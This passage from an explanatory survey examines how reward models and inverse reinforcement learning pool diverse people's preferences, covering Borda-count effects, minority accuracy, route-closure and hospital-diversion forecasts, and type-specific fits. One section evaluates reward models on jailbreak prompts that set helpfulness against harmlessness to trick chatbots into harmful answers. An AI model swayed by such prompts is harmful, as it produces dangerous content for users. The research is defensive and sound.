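| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Wins against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |
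| Fitted score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Answer X has more than twice the average utility of answer Y, and 60% of raters prefer it to Y. The fitted reward function still ranks Y first, because Y beats a third answer, Z, in nine comparisons out of ten. Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike.

The ranking also depends on which other answers the raters see. Without Z, X would lead Y by 0.41. If the raters saw three versions of Y instead of one and had no preference among them, X would win 60% of its comparisons and each version of Y would win 57.5%, so X would lead again. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer.

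Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can exploit this dependence by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60% who love X gain if some of them claim to prefer Z to Y. This lowers Y's Borda count without changing X's, and X comes first if slightly more than one in six of them do it. Asking for numerical ratings instead of choices would recover average utility from honest raters, but dishonest raters could exaggerate.

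Suppose a rater's utility for each answer is the population average plus a personal deviation. If these deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer (with mild restrictions on its shape), Borda count and average utility rank the answers in the same order. This condition is fairly natural, but it fails when some answers are more divisive than others.

Borda count is also the average, across raters, of an answer's percentile among each rater's utilities for all the answers. Intense likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they do in average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on simulated alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater's utility equals the number. Above 0.8, utility is twice the number for half the raters and zero for the rest, so the average still equals the number. The learned scores closely followed Borda count,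 which gives alternatives between 0.8 and 1 the same range of scores as those between 0.35 and 0.45.

Reward models cannot give every answer an arbitrary score, and this limit can lead them to contradict even unanimous preferences. Suppose all raters prefer a ten-word answer to the same answer with a superfluous word added, but 90% prefer a full 100-word answer to either. A reward that is linear in length, fitted to these preferences, will score the padded answer above the ten-word one. Halpern and colleagues report that such failures can occur with any reward that is linear in fixed features, for a broad family of fitting methods.

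### Helpfulness, harmlessness and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model fitted to both parts has no input showing which instruction a rater followed. This matters for *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request, because many of them work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness.

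Most of the harmful requests in the original data were in the harmlessness part, so the reward model could predict the instruction from the request. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite goal. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, each pair containing one safe and one harmful answer.

They also proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is then

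Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The other version gives probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A cautious developer can then compare answers by their 1st percentile instead of their mean, which penalises answers that some raters would score very low.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
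| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions also showed that the data were missing something. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the mixture. In the ten-score version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

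All the improvement on jailbreaks came from using the 1st percentile, since the means did worse than a single score. The test had only 187 pairs, and the two versions avoided about 9 and 22 more harmful answers than the single-score model. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so the effect on a finished chatbot is uncertain. Choosing by the 1st percentile suits jailbreaks because a serious harm should outweigh some helpfulness. When raters simply have different tastes, it would favour answers that nobody dislikes much.

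### Split votes in real data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. More than three quarters of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Differences over length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. The researchers used their own judgement to categorise the disagreements, and their agreement with each other was moderate.

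If the reward model could learn each pair's vote separately, a split vote would produce a small difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores hardly reflected disagreement. One model, trained to predict the raters' 1-to-5 ratings, separated the two answers by 1.57 points on average when the raters agreed and by 1.22 when they didn't. They also tested whether a small difference in scores helps to identify the split pairs. Single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing.

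A likely reason is that a reward model has to generalise from other prompts and answers, and has no information about which pairs are divisive. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice lowered its confidence on divisive pairs, but also on pairs where the raters agreed. On MultiPref, the predicted probability of the preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% for pairs without dissent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise notes that when each answer gets a single score, disagreement shrinks the difference between the scores, a form of attenuation.

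The original mean-and-variance form of distributional preference learning picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues improved it by using ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. Their version was as accurate as the ordinary model and identified split pairs better than guessing, with scores of 0.62 and 0.58, so it is useful for flagging pairs to check but far from reliable.

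### How badly minorities fare

Average accuracy can hide large differences between raters. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reward model predicts the choices of majority and minority raters in two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. It compared an ordinary pooled model with its own method, which trains a separate model for each group and then combines them into one that adapts to the rater.

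| Data and model | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| Personal-LLM, adapted to raters | 75.0% | 91.1% |
| DSP, pooled | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| DSP, adapted to raters | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The pooled model's minority accuracy on DSP was below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually predicted the opposite of what the minority chose, though its overall accuracy was 71.7%. Adapting to individuals does not solve the problem by itself. Two of the other adaptive methods in the study reached minority accuracies of 30.9% and 33.7% on DSP, close to the pooled model's, and did worse than the pooled model on Personal-LLM. The size of these gaps depends on the study's design, since Zhao and colleagues altered both datasets to include small minorities, such as three types with 5% of the users each, and Personal-LLM's raters are simulated.

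*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated raters with real ones. In the simulated Personal-LLM dataset, one of the eight raters agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model failed to capture this rater's preferences. In another simulated dataset, built around opposed tastes, the performance gap between methods reached 36%. The real data came from the five most active raters, who chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The raters were not unanimous on 49% of the pairs, but each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Pooled and personalised methods performed about equally well on this data, except for one method that did poorly on every dataset. Five raters are too few to rule out dissenting minorities in a larger group, but the result fits the theoretical argument in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with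 Reward Features* (2025) that adapting to individuals helps most when raters disagree considerably.

The largest test with real people also found little harm from pooling. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, one was trained on everyone's earlier ratings, one was also trained on that person's own ratings, and one was given a written description of the person.

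After the first answer, people chose the personally trained version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the unmodified version 22.0% and the version with the description 17.7%. After full conversations, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points out of 100 above the unmodified one, and the personally trained version 5.8 points above it. Pooling therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from personal training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a pooled model can partly adapt to people through their prompts, because people who ask about similar things often want similar answers.

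These are averages over all participants, so they could hide a minority that gained much more from personal training. The original dataset had only about 45 ratings per person, which limits what any method could learn about an individual. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a larger advantage on two datasets, including the one Kirk and colleagues used for training. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, a personalised reward predicted that user's other choices 10% to 15% better than a single reward, on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Predicting choices between existing answers is easier than holding a conversation that somebody prefers, which may explain part of the difference.

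Fitting a reward to each person can lower a reward model's scores on tests of safety and reasoning. These scores fell by up to 20% when Dong and colleagues adapted a reward model to individual simulated raters, but barely changed when they adapted it to real raters who had compared summaries.

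## Prediction and planning with a pooled reward

How much harm a pooled reward does depends on its use. It can be good enough for an engineer who only wants a machine to behave like the demonstrators in the setting where they gave their demonstrations. The same reward can be badly wrong for a forecaster who wants to know what the demonstrators will do after something changes, or for a planner who wants to choose what would be best for them.

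### Imitating demonstrators who nearly agree

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, prove the main guarantee for imitation. Demonstrator i has reward weights θ_i = θ* + η_i, where θ* is shared by everyone and η_i is a random personal deviation. Each demonstrator follows the best policy for their own weights and provides one trajectory. The engineer wants a policy that does well under θ*. Noothigattu and colleagues defend this standard with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people share moral rules much as speakers share a grammar, but apply them imperfectly. Their guarantee therefore treats personal deviations as errors.

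The baseline for the fitted policy is the *uniform mixture*, which picks a demonstrator at random at the start of each trajectory and follows that person's policy to the end. The return of any policy π under θ* is θ*·φ(π), where φ(π) is its feature expectations, so a fit that matches the average features in the recordings has about the same return as the mixture. The two returns differ only because of sampling error and the limited length of the recordings.

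Suppose there are d features with values between −1 and 1, and θ* has length at most 1. If the fitted policy matches the recorded averages to within ε/3, its return is within ε of the mixture's with probability 1 − δ, provided that the number of demonstrators n and the length of each trajectory L satisfy

n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) and L ≥ log_{1/γ}(3√d / ((1 − γ)ε)).

These requirements are very cautious. With three features, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, they call for 319,000 demonstrators and 91 steps from each to get returns accurate to within 1, when returns are at most about 35. In simulations with the same γ, Noothigattu and colleagues used 50 trajectories of 30 steps, and the fitted policy did almost exactly as well as the mixture.

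So far nothing depends on the demonstrators being alike. The result holds for any set of weights θ_i, including opposed ones. Similarity only matters for showing that the mixture itself is good. Let π* be the best policy under θ*, and π_i the policy of demonstrator i. Since π_i is the best policy for θ_i, it earns at least as much as π* under θ_i. Replacing θ_i by θ* + η_i and rearranging gives

θ*·φ(π*) − θ*·φ(π_i) ≤ η_i·(φ(π_i) − φ(π*)).

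The left side is how far demonstrator i falls short of the best policy. It can be large only if the personal deviation η_i is large. Two vectors of feature expectations differ by at most 2√d/(1 − γ) in length. If every weight deviates normally with standard deviation σ, the length of η_i averages at most σ√d. The average shortfall is therefore at most

2dσ/(1 − γ),

which is the result of order dσ that Noothigattu and colleagues prove for normal deviations. They also prove a version for distributions with somewhat heavier tails.

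The guarantee is useful only if the demonstrators are similar enough. Since θ* has length at most 1, no policy can fall short by more than 2√d/(1 − γ), whatever the demonstrators want. The guarantee improves on this limit only if σ√d is below 1, which means that a typical demonstrator's weights differ from θ* by less than the maximum length of θ*. With 100 features, σ must be below 0.1.

A similar argument applies if people differ in their legitimate preferences rather than through error. If person j is given the policy of a randomly chosen person i, the loss under j's own reward is at most (θ_j − θ_i)·(φ(π_j) − φ(π_i)). The difference between two people's weights is about √2 times as long as one person's deviation, so the bound rises only from 2dσ/(1 − γ) to about 2.8dσ/(1 − γ).

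Small deviations can add up when there are many features. Suppose there are 100 features and θ* values only the first. One option provides 0.25 of that feature, and the others provide every possible combination of the 99 worthless features. With σ = 0.01, a demonstrator who picks all the features they happen to like gains about 0.39 by their own reward, so about 99% of demonstrators choose a worthless option. Noothigattu and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the dependence on dσ is real. (They set the good option at dσ/2, or 0.5 here, which is too high for the example to work with many features, but a lower value repairs it.)

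More data do not remove the gap, and in the worst case no algorithm does better than the mixture. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this by constructing three versions of θ*, each of which makes a different one of three options best. In all three versions, a third of the demonstrators choose each option, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish the versions. Any algorithm must give some option a probability of one third or less, and if that option is best, the algorithm does no better than the mixture. With normal deviations, each shared weight that matters in this construction is only about half a standard deviation from zero, so the theorem provides little information about demonstrators who nearly agree.

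In their simulations, the mixture's return fell roughly in proportion to σ while σ was small. In one task, an agent crosses a room to fetch milk and should pass crying babies but avoid quiet ones. The mixture's return was 3.93 at σ = 0.5 and 0.39 at σ = 1, when the deviations were as large as the largest shared weight. In a sailing task with ten features, its return was 14.27 at σ = 0.5 and 9.84 at σ = 1.

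### When a route closes

Forecasting a response to change is harder, because a pooled reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do after the change. Suppose people can travel between two towns by coast road, coastal train or motorway. Half of them like the coast and value the three options at 3, 2 and 0. The other half value them at 0, 0 and 3. Everyone follows the softmax rule with β = 1. The table shows their choices before and after a landslide closes the coast road.

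| | Coast road (open) | Train (open) | Motorway (open) | Train (closed) | Motorway (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast lovers | 71% | 26% | 4% | 88% | 12% |
| Motorway lovers | 5% | 5% | 91% | 5% | 95% |
| Everyone | 38% | 15% | 47% | 46% | 54% |
| Pooled reward | 38% | 15% | 47% | 24% | 76% |

A flexible pooled reward, the logarithm of the average choice probability, is −0.98 for the coast road, −1.88 for the train and −0.75 for the motorway. It reproduces the first three shares exactly, but after the landslide it predicts that only 24% take the train instead of 46%. A rail company that relied on this forecast would run about half the trains it needs.

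Under the softmax rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The odds of train against motorway are 7.4 to 1 among coast lovers and 1 to 20 among motorway lovers, both before and after the closure. But for everyone together, the odds rise from 0.32 before the closure to 0.87 after it, so no single softmax agent can match both. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* notes that the property is too strong in many cases, and illustrates this with a choice between a car and two buses that differ only in colour.

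The odds change because the closure affects the two groups unequally. About 94% of the people on the coast road are coast lovers, and most of them like the train almost as much as the road, so 83% of all displaced travellers take the train. The pooled reward implies that only 24% do, because it has displaced travellers split between train and motorway in the same proportions as the people already using them.

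The error is smaller when the closed option attracts both groups more equally. If the railway closes instead, the pooled reward predicts that 44% of people will take the coast road, but the true figure is 50%. A pooled reward that predicts behavior well after one change may therefore predict it poorly after another.

Data from both before and after the closure would reveal the problem. The best single reward fitted to equal numbers of days with the road open and closed predicts that 24% take the train when the road is open and 38% when it is closed, but the true shares are 15% and 46%. An analyst with records from only one set of options would not see this mismatch.

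### Hospitals that disasters closed

Real closures of this kind are rare, but natural disasters have caused some. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2022), in *Using disaster-induced closures to evaluate discrete choice models of hospital demand*, studied six American hospitals closed by an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy. They fitted eight models to patients' choices before each disaster and used them to forecast *diversion ratios*, the shares of a closed hospital's patients who would go to each remaining hospital. They compared 94 forecasts with the actual ratios.

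All eight models underestimated the large diversions. The simplest one gives each hospital a single value for all patients, like the flexible pooled reward in the route example. In the main comparison, which left out planned admissions, this model's shortfall grew by about 6 points for each extra 10 percentage points of true diversion. The shortfall grew by about 4 points for models that also used patients' travel times and kept a separate value for each hospital.

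Raval and colleagues explain part of the difference by splitting a diversion ratio into two terms. If D_i is the probability that patient i would switch to a given hospital, and s_i is the probability that patient i would have used the closed one, the diversion ratio equals

average(D_i) + covariance(D_i, s_i) / average(s_i).

The covariance is positive when the people who relied on the closed option also like the same substitute. In the route example, the average is 46% and the covariance term adds 37 points, so 83% of displaced travellers take the train. With one reward for everybody, the covariance term is always zero.

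The model that best predicted where each patient would go used detailed groups based on postcode, illness and age, but it forecast diversion only about as well as a far simpler model with just travel times and a value for each hospital. Allowing for unrecorded differences in how much patients dislike travel reduced the remaining error by 20% to 25%. This test was slightly generous because the researchers used data from after the closures to set the size of those differences, though in one version they used only data from the other disasters.

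Differences between patients do not explain all the forecast errors, because doctors can also create hidden types. After the storm closed NYU Langone, 20% of its patients went to Lenox Hill, although one of the better models had forecast 7%. Many of NYU's doctors had moved there, and 45% of their admissions in that period were at Lenox Hill. In an example from Raval and colleagues, one doctor refers patients to three hospitals and another to only two of them. When the hospital that both doctors use most closes, a pooled model predicts that 30% of its patients will go to the hospital that only one doctor uses, but the true figure is 20%.

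These errors matter because American competition authorities use diversion ratios to judge hospital mergers. If few patients of one hospital seem likely to switch to the other, the merger seems to remove little competition. Raval and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their study that less accurate models could lead to laxer enforcement.

In principle, economists often judge models by such forecasts. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and others used an estimated model of car ownership to simulate lower taxes on new cars in Denmark. The tax had hardly varied, so past data gave little direct guidance. Rawat and Rust compare this to crash-testing a policy before adopting it. But Ho (2015), discussing the hospital study in *Industrial Reorganization*, observed that very few papers test models of this kind against real outcomes, although researchers and policy-makers use them widely.

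Raval and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy in stable conditions is a weak guide to its accuracy after conditions change. In *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (2021), machine-learning methods predicted patients' choices better than traditional models, but their advantage shrank after hospitals closed. *Mixed Logit Models*, British government guidance on transport forecasting, considers the ordinary logit perfectly adequate for many purposes. It recommends considering models that let tastes vary when tastes differ, when people choose repeatedly, or when the pattern of switching between options matters.

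### Carrying a reward into a new environment

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem in which the options stay the same but their consequences change. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an inferred reward as ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each environment, the policy that is best for the inferred reward comes within ε of the best return under the true reward. The demonstrators in this work act in different environments but share one true reward.

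In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of using recordings of drivers on a test track to plan how a car should drive in a city. The usual approach estimates a reward from the track data and then uses it to find the best policy for the city, so any error in the reward carries over into the policy. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, which removes the main effect of that error, and their tests on a sepsis treatment simulator support the theory.

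The method reduces sampling error but does not address the error in a pooled reward. Hao and colleagues assume that the recorded behaviour is the softmax policy of the reward that both environments share. Data from the test track cannot show that this assumption is false, since some reward always fits the pooled behaviour perfectly. If the drivers on the track wanted different things, better estimation would give a more precise estimate of the pseudo-true reward.

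Observing demonstrators in several environments is more promising. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine one demonstrator's reward. Its method chooses where to request the next demonstration, and in tests it needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which demonstrations from several environments are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even if they do not determine the reward.

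Demonstrations from a second environment can be used to check a reward pooled over a mixed population, as the records from before and after the landslide are. A single reward that fits well in two very different environments is better supported than one that fits perfectly in one. But the check can fail if each environment has different demonstrators. If we compare city drivers with country drivers, we cannot tell whether a misfit comes from differences between the drivers or from features that the reward leaves out.

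### Maximising the pooled reward

A planner who maximises a reward picks one best option, so an error in the ranking can affect everybody. Before the landslide, the pooled reward in the route example ranks the motorway first. If the planner sends everyone there, motorway lovers get 3 and coast lovers get 0, an average of 1.5. When people choose for themselves, they get 2.68 on average.

The coast road also averages 1.5, but the pooled reward ranks it lower because coast lovers divide their choices between the road and the train. Even if coast lovers were 55% of the population, the planner would choose the motorway, which would average 1.35, over the coast road, which would average 1.65. Adding an option that resembles one group's favourite therefore makes that group less likely to get what it wants.

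The planner can also miss a good compromise. Suppose each group values its own favourite at 3, the other group's at 0, and a third, compromise option at 2. The compromise has the highest average reward, but only 26% of people choose it, compared with 37% for each favourite, so the planner picks one of the favourites. The planner would choose the compromise only if both groups valued it at more than 2.36. If the same people had compared the options in pairs, as raters of chatbot answers do, the compromise would have won 57% of its comparisons with either favourite and ranked first in the pooled scores.

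With a reward that is linear in features, the planner may pick an option that few people would choose. Noothigattu and colleagues study a choice among three options with two features, in the amounts (1, 1), (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2). The shared weights are +1 on both features, and each person's weights deviate from them with standard deviation 1. With δ = 0.5, the balanced option is best under the shared weights, but only 22% of people choose it, because most people favour one feature strongly enough to prefer a lopsided option.

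The two lopsided options each contain 1.5 units of the features in total, while the balanced option contains 2. A linear pooled reward can therefore make the balanced option unpopular only by giving both features negative weights, and the maximum-entropy fit gives each a weight of −1.10. Given a choice between one unit of each feature and nothing, a planner with this reward would choose nothing, although 92% of the demonstrators would prefer the features. The quadratic reward in the two-target example also recommended something nobody wanted, but here the reward fits the demonstrations perfectly.

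This does not contradict the guarantee for imitation. On the original three options, the fitted softmax policy earns 1.61 under the shared weights, exactly as much as the uniform mixture, while the best option earns 2. The guarantee covers that policy in the original setting, but not a planner that maximises the fitted reward or applies it in other settings.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that an analyst can do better in such single decisions by modelling the variation between people. Their method assumes that people's weights deviate normally from a shared set, and it searches for the shared weights that would produce the observed proportion of people choosing each option. With 500 simulated demonstrators, it reliably found the balanced option at values of δ for which the most common choice was always lopsided. The method covers only single-decision tasks and needs data that rule out other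 explanations.

### Fitting a reward to each type

*Content consumption with latent viewer types*, a simulation in the documentation of the reward-inference package EconIRL, compares pooled and type-specific fits in a task with many steps. Its 250 simulated viewers repeatedly choose to watch one of three categories of video, each of which they tire of for a while after watching, or leave the feed. Half are "binge" viewers, with a weight of 4 on enjoyment and 0.05 on the penalty for repetition. The other half are "samplers", with 0.5 on enjoyment and 3 on both repetition and time.

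The table shows the *total variation distance* between each fitted policy and each type's true policy. This distance is 0 when the two policies are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The type-specific method sorts viewers into two groups and fits an adversarial model (AIRL) to each.

| Method | Distance from binge viewers | Distance from samplers |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum-entropy reward | 0.094 | 0.892 |
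| One AIRL reward | 0.364 | 0.960 |
| One AIRL reward per type | 0.331 | 0.640 |

Both pooled fits describe binge viewers far better than samplers, although the two groups are equally large. The documentation suggests that a pooled fit best describes whichever type is easier to fit. Another likely reason is that samplers leave early, so binge viewers make most of the recorded choices and count for more in the pooled fit. A company that used the pooled reward to design its feed would mostly be designing it for binge viewers.

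The type-specific method assigned 99.6% of viewers to the right group, but its policies were still poor. The pooled maximum-entropy reward described binge viewers much better, and the average distance over the two types was about 0.49 for both methods. The type-specific fit mainly helps the group that the pooled reward fits worse. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of splitting viewers by type from the effect of the estimator, because the study did not fit a maximum-entropy reward to each type.

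econirl's *AIRL-Het* describes another simulation, in which the same estimator did much better. Two types of reader chose between reading, waiting and leaving, and the fitted policies were within 0.06 of the true ones for both types. The inferred rewards also predicted well when the researchers removed an action (a loss of at most 0.007) or changed a reward (at most 0.015), but the loss rose to 0.119 when they changed the transitions. Separating the types therefore doesn't by itself make a reward reliable in a new environment. The test did not include a pooled fit, so it does not show how much separation helped.

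Type-specific fits also require richer data. The documentation recommends them when each person has repeated trajectories, the types behave differently enough to tell apart, and the analyst knows the reward of at least one action, such as leaving. It advises against them when each person appears only once or briefly.

Splitting the data also leaves each fit with fewer situations to learn from. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem for demonstrations of different tasks, where each task usually covers only a narrow range of states. It fits the tasks together but lets their rewards differ. The method assumes that the log-odds of choices in all the tasks are combinations of a few common patterns, an assumption that analysts can test on recorded behaviour. In experiments in three domains, the method recovered rewards better in states that a task's own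 demonstrations had not reached. With 128 tasks, it was also up to 13 times faster than fitting each task separately.
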